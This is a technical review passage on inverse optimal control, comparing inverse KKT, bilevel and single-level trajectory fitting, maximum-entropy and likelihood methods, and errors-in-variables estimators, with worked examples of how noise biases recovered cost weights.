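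In *Structured Jacobian Construction for Motion Optimization with High-Order Time Derivatives*, Ishigaki, Ayusawa and Yoshida (2026) use the simplest form of inverse KKT, with no constraints on the motion. They look for weights w that satisfy wᵀC = 0, are non-negative and sum to 1, where C collects the gradients of the cost terms. They focus mostly on computing C, deriving its entries analytically along the chain of links. In their experiments, this was faster than numerical or automatic differentiation at comparable accuracy. Such weights exist only if some weighting of the cost terms explains the motion perfectly. For other recordings, one has to minimise the length of wᵀC, as Englert and colleagues do.

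Fitting the trajectory directly is a bilevel problem, and even the simplest classes of bilevel problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all of them in time polynomial in their size. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2025) acknowledge that inverse KKT offers a polynomial-time algorithm when the data are free of noise and some weights fit them exactly. However, inverse KKT returns weights without computing the motion they produce, and Bečanović and colleagues object that papers using it rarely solve the forward problem afterwards to find that motion. This check takes one planning run per demonstration.

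## Choosing weights whose optimal trajectory matches the demonstration

Trajectory fitting makes this check the objective. It looks for the weights whose optimal trajectory runs closest to the recording. With several demonstrations x̂⁽ⁱ⁾, each in its own scene y⁽ⁱ⁾, the problem is

```
minimise over w    Σᵢ ‖ x*(w, y⁽ⁱ⁾) − x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ ‖²
where              x*(w, y) minimises f(x, y, w) over x
                   subject to  g(x, y) ≤ 0,  h(x, y) = 0
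```

The last two lines are the forward problem. Since one optimisation problem sits inside another, the whole is a bilevel problem.

### What the distance measures

Someone who teaches a robot by example usually wants to know how far its motions will be from the teacher's. Trajectory fitting minimises that distance directly and gives the error in centimetres or degrees, so an engineer can judge whether it is small enough. For *Inverse Optimal Control to Model Human Trajectories During Locomotion* (Maroger, Stasse and Watier, 2021), ten people walked to a table from 40 combinations of starting position and orientation. A typical walk lay 10.7 centimetres from the average walk on the same route, so a model with an error of ten centimetres predicts the average walk about as well as a typical person's own walk does. A stationarity residual can't be compared with this variation between walks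 because it is measured in cost per unit of movement.

Trajectory fitting also treats the demonstration as an optimal trajectory measured with some error, whereas inverse KKT takes gradients at the recorded positions as if the demonstrator had intended every one of them. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the weights that minimize the squared distance also make the recording most probable. The comparison can leave out unmeasured quantities, such as joint torques, because solving the forward problem provides them.

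The scale of the cost also doesn't affect trajectory fitting. In the earlier example with two demonstrations on a rail, the weight ratio that inverse KKT recovered depended on the normalisation. Trajectory fitting puts the optimum at x₁ = 1.25, midway between the two stops, so the weight ratio is 1.67 under every normalisation.

One still has to choose how to measure the distance between the trajectories. Albrecht (2013), in *Modeling and numerical solution of inverse optimal control problems*, uses two distances, one comparing positions at equal times and the other comparing them after equal fractions of the path. If a teacher draws the right curve but starts slowly, the first distance is large and the second is zero. Maroger and colleagues add the error in position, in metres, to half the error in orientation, in radians, because the two terms then have similar magnitudes. A different factor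 could give different cost weights. An ordinary squared distance also treats a two-millimetre error the same at a door handle as in mid-air, although it matters more at the handle.

The more serious assumption is that the recording differs from the optimum only because of measurement error. If the teacher moved badly, the method still searches for the optimal trajectory closest to the bad motion.

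### Planning inside the search

Mombaur, Truong and Laumond built the best-known version of this method in 2010 to model how people walk to a given position and orientation. They wanted to use the recovered cost on a humanoid robot. Their model ignores the individual steps and describes the walker as a point with a heading, which can accelerate forwards, sideways and in rotation. As Maroger and colleagues write it, the cost of a walk of duration T is

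```
∫₀ᵀ ( α₀ + α₁u₁² + α₂u₂² + α₃u₃² + α₄ψ² ) dt
```

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the forward, sideways and turning accelerations, and ψ is the angle between the walker's heading and the direction of the target. The constant α₀ puts a price on time. Because of ψ, the best path from a door to a table differs from the best path back, as it does for people.

The procedure has two layers:

1. The outer layer proposes a set of weights.
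2. The inner layer plans the optimal walk for each recorded start and goal under these weights. It uses multiple shooting, which cuts the motion into short segments, simulates each one separately and adjusts them until their ends meet.
3. The outer layer measures the distance between planned and recorded walks.
4. From the errors of the weights tried so far, it chooses the next set, and the cycle repeats until the error stops falling.

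The outer layer uses only the values of the error, not its derivatives, so the planner can be a black box and can be replaced freely. However, the search needs many evaluations.

Maroger and colleagues reused the scheme with an open-source planner. Because this planner could not enforce the end position as a strict constraint, they replaced the constraint with four extra cost terms, which brought the number of weights to nine. The planner also needed a fixed duration, so they added a third layer that searches for the best T. Planning one walk with the final weights took 1.45 seconds on average, so evaluating one set of weights on all 40 routes, one after another, would take about a minute.

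The two groups' weights are easiest to compare after dividing each set by its weight on time:

| Feature | Mombaur, Truong and Laumond | Maroger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 1 | 1 |
| Forward acceleration | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 | 2.56 |
| Turning acceleration | 1.7 | 0.0000001 |
| Heading away from the target | 5.2 | 1.27 |

The recordings, the planners and the treatment of the end point all differed, so the table does not show that either set is wrong. Four of the nine weights that Maroger and colleagues report were 10.00 or 0.000001 before rescaling. These round values may be limits of the search range, in which case the data did not determine them. The second column is therefore not enough to conclude that people do not mind turning sharply.

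The fitting error can also jump as the weights change. In Albrecht's minimal example, the inner problem is to choose x between −1 and 1 to minimise xy, where the outer problem sets y. The best x is −1 for any positive y and 1 for any negative y. Similarly, a tiny change in the weights can switch a robot arm's optimal path from one side of a post to the other. At y = 0 every x is equally good, and Albrecht adopts the usual "optimistic" convention that the inner problem then returns the solution that is best for the outer problem, here the one closest to the data.

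In practice, planners for such problems return a local optimum that depends on where they start. If the teacher passed the post on the higher-cost side, a planner started on the lower-cost side may never produce a similar motion, and the search will then reject weights that could be correct. Starting the planner from the demonstration reduces this risk.

### Making the trajectory a variable

A two-layer search spends most of its time optimising trajectories for weights that it then discards. The single-level reformulation avoids this by adjusting the weights and the trajectory together. It makes the trajectory a variable of the outer problem and replaces the inner optimisation with its KKT conditions. For one demonstration and equality constraints only, with the weights written as an argument of the Lagrangian, the two approaches compare as follows:

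```
                  Inverse KKT               Single-level trajectory fitting

minimise over     w, ν                      w, ν, x
the quantity      ‖ ∇ₓL(x̂, w, ν) ‖²         ‖ x − x̂ ‖²
subject to        normalised weights        normalised weights

∇ₓL(x, w, ν) = 0

h(x, y) = 0
```

Inverse KKT and the single-level method use the same stationarity equation. Inverse KKT evaluates it at the recorded trajectory x̂ and minimises the violation. The single-level method finds a trajectory that satisfies the equation exactly, while minimising its distance from the recording.

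If the point on a line with no wall has cost w₁x² + w₂(x − 1)² and stopped at 0.7, inverse KKT minimises (2w₁ · 0.7 − 2w₂ · 0.3)², where only the weights are unknown. The single-level method minimises (x − 0.7)² subject to 2w₁x + 2w₂(x − 1) = 0. Both give weights of 0.3 and 0.7 here. But the single-level problem is not convex, because x is also unknown, so the solver needs a starting guess and may stop at a local minimum.

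Because this problem is already nonconvex, estimating other unknowns along with the weights adds little difficulty. Albrecht, for example, also estimates nonlinear parameters of the cost function in a model of people who walk past someone crossing their path.

The reformulation also changes the problem slightly. When the forward problem is not convex, the solver can return stationary trajectories that are not optimal, so, as Albrecht notes, the smallest error it finds is only a lower bound on the error of the bilevel problem. Suppose the cost is (x² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1, and the recorded value is 0.1. The derivative of the cost is also zero at x = 0, a local maximum, so the single-level method can report a fit with an error of 0.1. But a planner that minimises this cost would go to −1 or 1, and the nearer of these is 0.9 from the recorded value. Running the planner once with the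 recovered weights would reveal this discrepancy.

Albrecht and colleagues applied inverse optimal control to human reaching in 2011. In *A bilevel optimization approach to obtain optimal cost functions*, Albrecht, Leibold and Ulbrich (2012) asked which combination of cost functions from the literature best reproduces recorded arm movements, using a three-dimensional model of the arm's dynamics. Albrecht's dissertation sets out the single-level method in full and extends it to drivers changing lanes and to people walking. The method approximates the motion by polynomials on short time intervals, adds the KKT conditions of the resulting problem as constraints, and solves the whole problem with a general-purpose solver. Albrecht tests the method by planning motions with a known cost, adding noise, and trying to recover the cost from a different starting guess. This is a useful test of the solver,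 but it cannot show whether people minimise any of the candidate costs.

In 2023, Colombel, Daney and Charpillet proposed another way to combine the two ideas, which Bečanović and colleagues describe. For a given trajectory, the stationarity equations are linear in the weights and multipliers, so they have a non-zero solution only if the columns of their coefficient matrix are linearly dependent. That requires a certain determinant, which depends only on the trajectory, to be zero. Among the trajectories that meet this condition, the method finds the one closest to the recording and then applies inverse KKT to it, where the residual can reach zero. But the determinant and its gradient are slow to compute, so the researchers had to describe each motion by a low-degree polynomial, which rules out many shapes of movement.

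### A test on a two-joint arm

In a 2024 Humanoids conference paper, Bečanović and colleagues tested the single-level method in simulation. A two-link arm starts out hanging almost straight down and has 1.2 seconds to bring its hand to a point in front of the body. Each link is one metre long and weighs one kilogram. The trajectory has 120 samples. The cost is a weighted sum of five features, which penalise joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of joint torque.

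Different weights produce visibly different motions. If the cost includes only torque, the arm first swings backwards to gain momentum from gravity. If it includes only hand velocity, the hand moves in a straight line.

The researchers planned one motion with known weights and added random noise to the joint angles. They used 11 noise levels for each joint, from 0.1° to 10°, and tried combinations of the two joints' levels. For each combination, they started from random weights, solved the forward problem once to obtain a first trajectory, and then let the solver adjust the five weights, roughly 700 trajectory variables and nearly 500 multipliers together. The problem is large, but each constraint links only neighbouring time steps, so the solver can exploit the many zeros in the matrix of derivatives.

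The single-level method took 0.549 seconds on average and the bilevel method 8.240 seconds, about 15 times as long. The single-level method had exact derivatives, while the bilevel method used a derivative-free outer search like that of Mombaur, Truong and Laumond, so the gap reflects the use of derivatives as well as the number of levels. Bečanović and colleagues mention, but did not test, a third option that keeps both levels and computes the outer gradient by implicit differentiation, which differentiates the KKT equations at the planned trajectory to find how it shifts with the weights. Englert and colleagues separately compared the run times of inverse KKT and a black-box search on a box-sliding task.

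The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Bečanović and colleagues report that few noise levels led to large errors in the weights and that the trajectory error grew linearly with the noise. In the case with the median trajectory error, the noise was about 2.5° on one joint and 0.1° on the other, and the error was 2.37°. They define this error as the distance between the recovered trajectory and the true, noise-free one. An error that large is surprising, since fitting five weights to 240 joint angles should average out most of the noise. One would expect the distance to the noisy recording to be about that large, and the symbols they use for this case are also consistent with that distance. If that is what they measured, the error would grow with the noise however good the method was.

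They also state that the single-level method produces the same solutions as the bilevel one. They give running times for both, but errors only for the single-level method.

At some noise levels, the recovered trajectory was close to the true one although the weights were not. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to correlated features such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the optimal motion, so the solver can do this to fit a little more of the noise. They expect more than one demonstration to help. These errors in the weights may be harmless if a robot only has to reproduce the motion, but they matter to someone who wants to know what a person was minimising or plans to use the cost for a different task.

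### The verdict on inverse KKT

In the same paper, Bečanović and colleagues write that inverse KKT "should not be used as it is formulated currently", and present this as the research community's view. Their experiment did not include inverse KKT. They rely on earlier work, including a study by Colombel and colleagues that found large errors with only 0.1° of noise, and proofs that the method is statistically inconsistent with noisy data.

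The experiment thus supports one half of the comparison, that trajectory fitting can work with noisy recordings, but the conditions were favourable. The recording was an optimal motion plus random noise, as trajectory fitting assumes, and the solver had the correct features and the correct model of the arm. The comparison by Johnson and colleagues used no noise, which favoured the residual method. Bečanović and colleagues call their results preliminary and point out that the simulated dynamics are linear, three of the five features are convex and only one constraint is nonlinear.

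Confidence in the case against inverse KKT on noisy data is also fairly recent. *Uncovering optimal strategies in human motion through inverse optimal control* (Bečanović, 2023) still listed resilience to noise and the choice of loss function among the field's open questions. The case may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from studies that ran the method.

Bečanović and colleagues acknowledge that their solver could return saddle points or maxima instead of minima. This did not happen in their simulations, and they suggest that human recordings would lead the solver to a minimum because they are already close to one. They also leave out inequality constraints, arguing that people rarely move at their physical limits. This is reasonable for reaching through free space, but it is a bigger omission for a robot that has to keep within its joint limits or press against a table.

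### Why inequalities are difficult

With inequalities, the single-level problem also has to include dual feasibility and complementary slackness. Put the wall at 0.6 back on the line, and let s = 0.6 − x be the gap between the point and the wall. The additional conditions are

```
s ≥ 0,    λ ≥ 0,    s λ = 0
```

In inverse KKT, s is read from the recording, so the last condition only determines whether λ must be zero. In the single-level method, s and λ are both unknown, and the pairs that satisfy the conditions form an L. One arm has s = 0 and any force λ, and the other has λ = 0 and any gap s. The solver must determine which arm applies for every inequality at every time step.

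Standard solvers are poorly suited to this shape. Interior-point methods approach a solution through points where every inequality holds strictly, and the L has no such points, because s and λ cannot both be positive when their product is zero. Albrecht explains that two standard constraint qualifications, linear independence and the weaker Mangasarian-Fromowitz condition, fail at every feasible point. On the arm where λ = 0, for example, the gradient of the product sλ points in the same direction as the gradient of λ, so the constraint gradients are linearly dependent. At the corner, the gradient of the product is zero. Solvers search for multipliers that satisfy the outer problem's own KKT conditions, and without these qualifications such multipliers may not exist.

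The common remedy is to replace sλ = 0 with sλ ≤ δ for a small positive δ, solve the problem, then repeatedly reduce δ and solve again from the previous answer. While δ is 0.01, a wall can push with a force of 0.3 from up to 0.033 away. Albrecht instead rounds off only the corner of the L and keeps the exact condition elsewhere. With a small enough δ, this changes the problem only where the gap and the force are both nearly zero, as when the point barely touches the wall. For interior-point solvers, he describes a variant that also lets s and λ become slightly negative, so that some room remains around the L as the solver approaches the answer.

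## Modelling noise and suboptimality with probabilities

People don't repeat movements exactly, so if someone slides a cup to the same mark twenty times, it stops in twenty slightly different places. If the cost has a single minimum, at most one of these is optimal. Inverse KKT and trajectory fitting can still be used on such data, but the choice of which mismatch to minimise implies an assumption about how people err. For instance, minimising the squared stationarity residual makes statistical sense if the demonstrator's errors add noise of the same variance to every entry of the cost gradient, though there is no obvious reason why a human arm would behave that way.

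A statistical method assumes an explicit formula for the probability of each possible recording under given weights, then looks for the weights that make the actual recordings most probable. Anyone can dispute the formula or check it against the scatter of repeated attempts. To combine independent demonstrations, the modeller multiplies their probabilities, and a recording with large expected errors automatically counts for less.

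### Noisy actors and noisy sensors

Suppose the point on the line, with no wall, stops twice, and a camera records the stops at 0.65 and 0.85. The demonstrator may have aimed for 0.75 and missed by 0.1 each time, or she may have stopped at 0.75 both times and the camera was off by 0.1. People tend to take more care where mistakes matter more, so the size of the errors is evidence about her cost function if she made them, but only about the camera if they are measurement errors.

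Whether errors come from the demonstrator or from the measurement can change the recovered weights. Suppose a hand reaches for a target many times, and its recorded end positions have a standard deviation of 1 cm sideways and 2 cm in depth. If the hand moved that way, the demonstrator seems to care more about sideways errors. But cameras often measure depth poorly, and if the extra scatter comes from the camera, that conclusion is wrong. A recording of a person usually contains both kinds of error, and the recorded positions alone are rarely enough to separate them.

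The system itself can also be random, as when the cup skids on a wet patch. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) deals with this case and assumes exact recordings.

### Probability falls exponentially with cost

Levine and Koltun model a noisy actor. They adopt the maximum-entropy model, which they credit to Ziebart and colleagues (2008):

```
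P(x̂) = exp(−f(x̂, w)) / Z        Z = ∫ exp(−f(x, w)) dx
```

Raising the cost of a trajectory by 1 makes it about 2.7 times less probable. The demonstrator almost always picks a low-cost trajectory when the alternatives differ greatly in cost, and chooses nearly at random when they cost about the same. The model is called maximum entropy because this distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same average cost, so it adds the least structure beyond that average. Levine and Koltun write the model with rewards and with probabilities over actions. In a deterministic system the actions determine the states, so x here stands for whatever the demonstrator is free to choose.

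Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible trajectory. Earlier work computed it by dynamic programming on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In Levine and Koltun's tests, this method became intractable for simulated arms with more than two links.

They avoid the sum with a Laplace approximation, which replaces the cost by its second-order expansion around the demonstration. With g for the gradient of the cost at x̂, H for its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) and d = x − x̂ for the deviation, the steps are

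```
f(x)  ≈  f(x̂) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀH d

Z     ≈  exp(−f(x̂)) ∫ exp(−gᵀd − ½ dᵀH d) dd
      =  exp(−f(x̂)) · exp(½ gᵀH⁻¹g) · (2π)^(n/2) · |H|^(−½)

−log P(x̂)  ≈  ½ gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ log|H| + constant
```

Here n is the number of free quantities in the trajectory, and the integral is a standard Gaussian integral. The factor exp(−f(x̂)) cancels in P, so P depends only on the slope and curvature of the cost around the demonstration, not on the demonstration's total cost. The method therefore needs only local optimality. A trajectory with a much lower cost on the far side of an obstacle would raise the true Z, but the expansion does not include it.

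As in inverse KKT, the computer evaluates all derivatives at the demonstration and never runs a planner. The slowest step is solving a linear system for H⁻¹g, which takes time proportional to the cube of the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to linear time by linearising the dynamics around the demonstration.

### Comparison with the inverse KKT loss

Without constraints, the inverse KKT loss is gᵀg. The first term of the new objective, ½gᵀH⁻¹g, uses the same gradient g but weights it by the inverse curvature H⁻¹. For a quadratic cost, this term is exactly the difference between the demonstration's cost and the minimum cost.

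In one dimension, we can write all three criteria in terms of the distance d between the demonstration and the optimum and the curvature H of a quadratic cost:

| Method | Error of one demonstration |
| --- | --- |
| Inverse KKT | H²d² |
| Maximum entropy | ½Hd² − ½ log H |
| Trajectory fitting | d² |

The inverse KKT loss thus favours flat costs. The maximum-entropy objective depends less steeply on the curvature, and its logarithmic term penalises flat costs.

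The logarithm also rules out setting all weights to zero, because as they approach zero, so does |H|, and −½ log|H| grows without limit. The scale of the weights therefore needs no separate normalisation. In the earlier example with two demonstrations on a rail, the weight ratio from inverse KKT depended on the normalisation. After substituting x₂ = 2 − x₁ to remove the constraint, the maximum-entropy objective has its minimum at weights of 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.67, which is the same as in trajectory fitting.

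The approximation is valid only if H is positive definite, since otherwise the integral diverges. This condition excludes maxima and saddle points, which inverse KKT can accept. It also makes starting weights hard to find. Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian, in terms of costs, is the identity matrix. They double its weight until H is positive definite for every demonstration, then force that weight back to zero over a series of optimisations.

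If the cost is linear in the weights, then g and H are too, so the objective is convex in the weights wherever H is positive definite. But minimizing it is not a quadratic program, so it needs a more general solver than inverse KKT does.

### The scale of the weights becomes a measure of precision

Take the cost wx², whose optimum is 0 for every positive w, and demonstrations that stop around 0 with a mean squared deviation of 0.01. The gradient is 2wx̂ and the second derivative is 2w, so the average of the objective is

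```
0.01 w − ½ log(2w)
```

Its derivative is zero when 0.01 = 1/(2w), which gives w = 50. With this weight, the model predicts normally distributed stops with the observed variance, 1/(2w) = 0.01. The average inverse KKT loss for the same data is 0.04w², which is smallest at w = 0.

A demonstrator with twice the scatter would have a mean squared deviation of 0.04 and a weight of 12.5. Both weights put the optimum at 0, so a robot that minimises the cost moves the same way with either. The scale now indicates how precisely the demonstrator moved. In the hand example, a standard deviation of 1 cm sideways and 2 cm in depth gives the sideways feature four times the weight of the depth feature. This is right if the scatter comes from the demonstrator's movements, but wrong if it comes from the camera.

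For the stops at 0.65 and 0.85, the recovered weights are 12.5 and 37.5. Their ratio is still one to three, and their sum of 50 again follows from the mean squared deviation of 0.01.

### Tests and an objection

Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated task in which a point moves across a plane with one rewarding peak and four pits. They supplied example paths that were either globally optimal or only locally optimal. With locally optimal examples, their method converged to the correct behaviour, while the grid-based maximum-entropy method and another earlier method did not, however many examples they received.

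Levine and Koltun also used sixteen 13-second human examples in a driving simulator to learn three driving styles, this time with a nonlinear reward function. For the aggressive style, the learned drives averaged 158.1 km/h and the held-out human drives averaged 158.2 km/h. The match was worse for the tailgating style, where the learned drives averaged 97.5 km/h and the human ones 115.3 km/h. The learned tailgater also never got in front of the other cars, whereas the human driver spent 7 seconds there. Levine and Koltun say that the learned statistics closely resemble the human ones, but this overstates the match for tailgating.

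Englert and colleagues concede that this approach handles noisy and suboptimal demonstrations better than theirs. They object that the maximum-entropy approach is meant for linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, which are rare in robot trajectory optimisation. This objection does not apply to Levine and Koltun's general objective, which expands any smooth reward around the demonstration and requires no assumption about the dynamics. Only the fast version linearises the dynamics, and Levine and Koltun found that the slower version produced similar results.

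A better objection is that the method has no hard constraints. In their test with a point that had to touch a line, Englert and colleagues had to turn the contact into a cost feature for Levine and Koltun's method:

| | Inverse KKT with features | Levine and Koltun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on 4 training motions | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| Error on 8 test motions | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Distance from the line in testing | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0011 |

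The trajectory errors are too similar to favour either method on so few motions, but the gap at the line follows directly from the formulation. Englert and colleagues mention no added noise in this test, so it provides little evidence about the advantage they concede.

The expansion can also approximate Z poorly when the cost is far from quadratic. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) instead samples trajectories from the model with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a trajectory toward lower cost and adds random noise. Path-integral methods sample around the demonstrations. Sampling helps with the approximation, but these methods still assume the exponential form, which Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, call a strong assumption that does not always hold in practice.

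### Likelihood with inequality constraints

*Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers* (Menner and Zeilinger, 2020) combines a noise model with the KKT conditions. It treats the recorded control inputs as the optimal inputs plus normally distributed errors, and allows a similar error in the initial state. These errors represent a person misjudging where the system starts and executing her plan imperfectly. Unlike in the maximum-entropy model, the size of the errors does not depend on the cost, so the scale of the weights remains undetermined.

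When the size of the measurement errors is known, the method is trajectory fitting with each distance weighted by the precision of the measurement. Menner and Zeilinger mainly add a way to find which constraints are active when the data are noisy.

To see why this is difficult, suppose the demonstrator stops at 0.75 in a scene without a wall. In a second scene, she stops against a wall at 0.6, but the camera records 0.58. Inverse KKT therefore treats the wall as inactive and sets its multiplier to zero. If the weights must sum to 1, it recovers 0.335 and 0.665 instead of the true 0.25 and 0.75. In their 2025 work on constraint relaxation, Rickenbach and colleagues point out that a recording with Gaussian measurement noise has zero probability of lying exactly on a constraint.

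Menner and Zeilinger search over the possible sets of active constraints by branch and bound, a technique that skips candidates once a bound shows that they cannot win. In the example, with equal noise in both scenes, a higher likelihood means a smaller sum of squared errors:

1. Assume that no constraint is active and find the best-fitting trajectories that some weights make optimal. Both scenes then have the same optimum, which cannot lie beyond the wall. The best choice is 0.6, with an error of 0.15² + 0.02² = 0.0229.
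2. For each constraint, find the best-fitting trajectories that touch it, without requiring that any weights make them optimal. Dropping this requirement can only improve the fit, so the result is a bound. Discard the constraint if its bound is no better than the result of the first step. Touching the wall gives a bound of 0.02² = 0.0004, so the wall stays.
3. Compute the same kind of bound for every combination of the remaining constraints and sort the combinations by it.
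4. Solve the full problem for each combination in that order, and stop when the next bound is no better than the best solution so far. With the wall active, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 achieve the bound of 0.0004, so the search ends.

The second step removes constraints that the recorded motion clearly never reached. The number of combinations can still be enormous if many constraints remain, for example when an arm moves close to several joint limits for many time steps.

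For unconstrained linear systems with quadratic costs, Menner and Zeilinger prove that the expected log-likelihood is highest at the true weights and all their positive multiples, provided the method also estimates the initial state. For the convex residual method, the minimum of the expected loss generally lies elsewhere. The likelihood estimates can still be biased in small samples, but an estimator of this kind can be consistent only if its expected objective is optimal at the true weights.

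In simulation, they controlled a point with a position and a velocity by an input limited to ±1, and also tried a nonlinear variant. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of noise levels and compared the optimal inputs under the true and recovered weights. The error of the convex method grew fastest with the noise. Estimating the initial state helped even when its recording was nearly exact. On the linear system, the median computation times were:

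| Method | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Convex residual method | 0.15 |
| Likelihood with a fixed initial state | 1.19 |
| Likelihood with an estimated initial state | 3.07 |

The simulated noise followed the same normal distribution that the likelihood methods assume, so the comparison favours them.

### Noise in the regressors

In ordinary regression, random errors in the output average out. Suppose y = 2x exactly. If we measure y with random errors, a least-squares line still has a slope of 2 on average. If we instead measure x with random errors that vary as much as x does, the slope falls to about 1, and more data does not correct it. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

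Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, show that inverse KKT has this structure. If U is the sequence of control inputs and β contains the weights and multipliers, stationarity is the linear equation

```
J(U) β = 0
```

The right-hand side is exactly zero, and all the noise is in the recorded U. This noise enters through J, the matrix of gradients that multiplies the unknowns, and adds a term that depends on β to the expected squared residual. Least squares is therefore biased towards weights that keep this term small, whether or not they are correct. The size of the bias depends on the features and the noise.

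Their remedy is to estimate the noise-free inputs together with the weights. They model the D demonstrations U_d as noisy copies of one optimal sequence U. If the noise is normally distributed, they minimise

```
Σ_d (U − U_d)ᵀ C⁻¹ (U − U_d)  +  D (J(U)β)ᵀ R⁻¹ (J(U)β)  +  prior terms
```

subject to the remaining KKT conditions. C is the covariance of the demonstrator's errors, and R, which the user chooses, sets how much violation of stationarity to allow. The first term measures the distance to the recordings, as in trajectory fitting. The second is the stationarity residual from inverse KKT, evaluated at the estimated trajectory instead of the recorded one. The prior terms express what the user believes about U and β beforehand.

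Rickenbach and colleagues estimate C and find a starting point by sampling. They draw β, U and C in turn, each from its distribution given the current values of the other two, and use averages over many rounds as the estimates.

If the distribution of the noise is unknown, they use total least squares, which drops the second term and the priors and requires J(U)β = 0 exactly. The procedure alternates between solving for U and β and re-estimating C from the scatter of the demonstrations. For a fixed C, this is the single-level reformulation of trajectory fitting, with a weighted distance. Correcting inverse KKT for noise in this way therefore leads to its main competitor, which is non-convex and has difficulties with complementary slackness.

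Rickenbach and colleagues prove that both estimators are consistent for linear systems with quadratic features, flat-sided constraint sets and noise that averages to zero, provided the solver finds the global minimum. The proof shows that the true weights minimise the objective in the limit of infinite data, but it does not rule out other weights that also minimise it.

Assuming a single optimal sequence is also demanding, because a teacher would have to repeat the same motion from the same starting point, whereas people often vary the scene to teach a general skill. For a fixed C, the distance term depends on the demonstrations only through their average, so one could try averaging them first and then applying inverse KKT. Rickenbach and colleagues suggest this as a starting guess but give no separate figures for it. Averaging would remove much of the noise, but if the average fell just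 short of a wall, the wall would still look inactive.

They tested the estimators on a spring with a damper, a model of a steered vehicle and a model of blood glucose under insulin treatment. The table gives the root mean square error of the recovered weights, averaged over ten runs, with noise expressed as a percentage of the mean input:

| System | Method | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
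| Spring and damper | Inverse KKT | 2.78 | 1.59 | 2.08 |
| Spring and damper | Normal noise model | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Vehicle | Inverse KKT | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Vehicle | Normal noise model | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Vehicle | Total least squares | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Glucose | Inverse KKT | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Glucose | Total least squares | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The errors-in-variables estimators were more accurate in every comparison, but the results don't show how much of the difference was due to noise in the regressors. On the vehicle, the error of inverse KKT barely changed between 5 and 20 per cent noise. Either the method had already failed completely at the lowest noise level, or something other than noise caused the error. The true weights for the vehicle were 10, 10, 3, 3, 8 and 5, and guessing 6.5 for all of them would have given an error of about 3.0. On the glucose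 model, inverse KKT was nearly as accurate as the errors-in-variables estimator at the two lower noise levels.

The new estimators took 52 to 110 seconds per experiment on average, for motions of only 10 or 20 time steps. Rickenbach and colleagues also had to carefully tune how the solver handled complementary slackness for each system.

Wang and colleagues criticise an errors-in-variables method of this kind for relying on local optimisation and handling only motions of finite length. Their own method avoids estimating the noise-free trajectory. Its optimality conditions depend on the recordings only through averages, such as the mean squared position, which can be corrected if the noise is known. If a sensor's errors average to zero and have a variance of 0.01, the recorded mean square is too high by 0.01. Wang and colleagues combine such corrections with the equations of motion and then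 recover the cost by convex optimisation. They prove that the whole procedure is consistent, but the noise distribution must be known in advance. This is reasonable to expect for a calibrated sensor but much harder for a person's own errors.

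## How noisy and suboptimal demonstrations distort the recovered weights

Noise can scatter the recovered weights, so that two recordings of the same motion give different weights. It can also bias them toward wrong values, and adding demonstrations reduces the scatter but not the bias. The theoretical case against inverse KKT is mostly about bias, although scatter may be the bigger problem for someone who teaches a robot with three or four demonstrations.

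### The bias on the rail

The point on the rail shows where the bias comes from. It slides along x₁ + x₂ = 2 towards a target at (2, 2) and stops at (1.5, 0.5), which makes the true weights 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose the demonstrator stops there every time, but the camera adds independent errors e₁ and e₂ to the two coordinates, each with mean zero and variance σ². Once the multiplier is eliminated, the inverse KKT loss of one recording is

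```
½ ( 3w₂ − w₁ + 2w₁e₁ − 2w₂e₂ )²
```

The errors average to zero, but their squares do not, so the expected loss is

```
½ (3w₂ − w₁)²  +  2σ² (w₁² + w₂²)
```

The first term is the loss without noise, which is zero at the true weights. The second term comes from the noise and, among weights that sum to 1, is smallest when they are equal. The sum of the two terms has its minimum at

```
w₁ = (3 + σ²) / (4 + 2σ²)
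```

With σ = 0.5, the recovered weight is 0.722 instead of 0.75, and more demonstrations would not bring it closer. A robot that minimises the recovered cost would stop at x₁ = 1.444 instead of 1.5.

Trajectory fitting does not have this bias here. When the weights sum to 1, the optimal point is (2w₁, 2w₂), and fitting sets the weights so that this point is the one on the rail closest to the average of the recordings. The errors cancel in that average, so the recovered w₁ tends to 0.75. By contrast, the inverse KKT loss multiplies the errors by the unknown weights, which is the errors-in-variables problem described earlier.

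The normalisation affects the size of the bias and even its direction. Suppose the errors come from the demonstrator, who stays on the rail but stops at slightly different places. The errors in the two coordinates are then equal and opposite, and the noise term becomes 2σ²(w₁ + w₂)². If the weights must sum to 1, this term is constant and there is no bias. If w₁ is fixed at 1, the solver can reduce the term by shrinking w₂, and with σ = 0.5 it returns w₂ = 0.2 instead of 1/3. The ratio w₁ : w₂, whose true value is 3, tends to the following values:

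| Normalisation | Independent errors, σ = 0.5 | Errors along the rail, σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ + w₂ = 1 | 2.6 | 3 |
| w₁ = 1 | 3.3 | 5 |
| w₂ = 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

All of these numbers reflect the fact that minimizing the inverse KKT error H²d² favors flat costs. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 happens to fix the curvature along this rail, but with many features and many directions of movement, a single condition on the weights can't fix every curvature.

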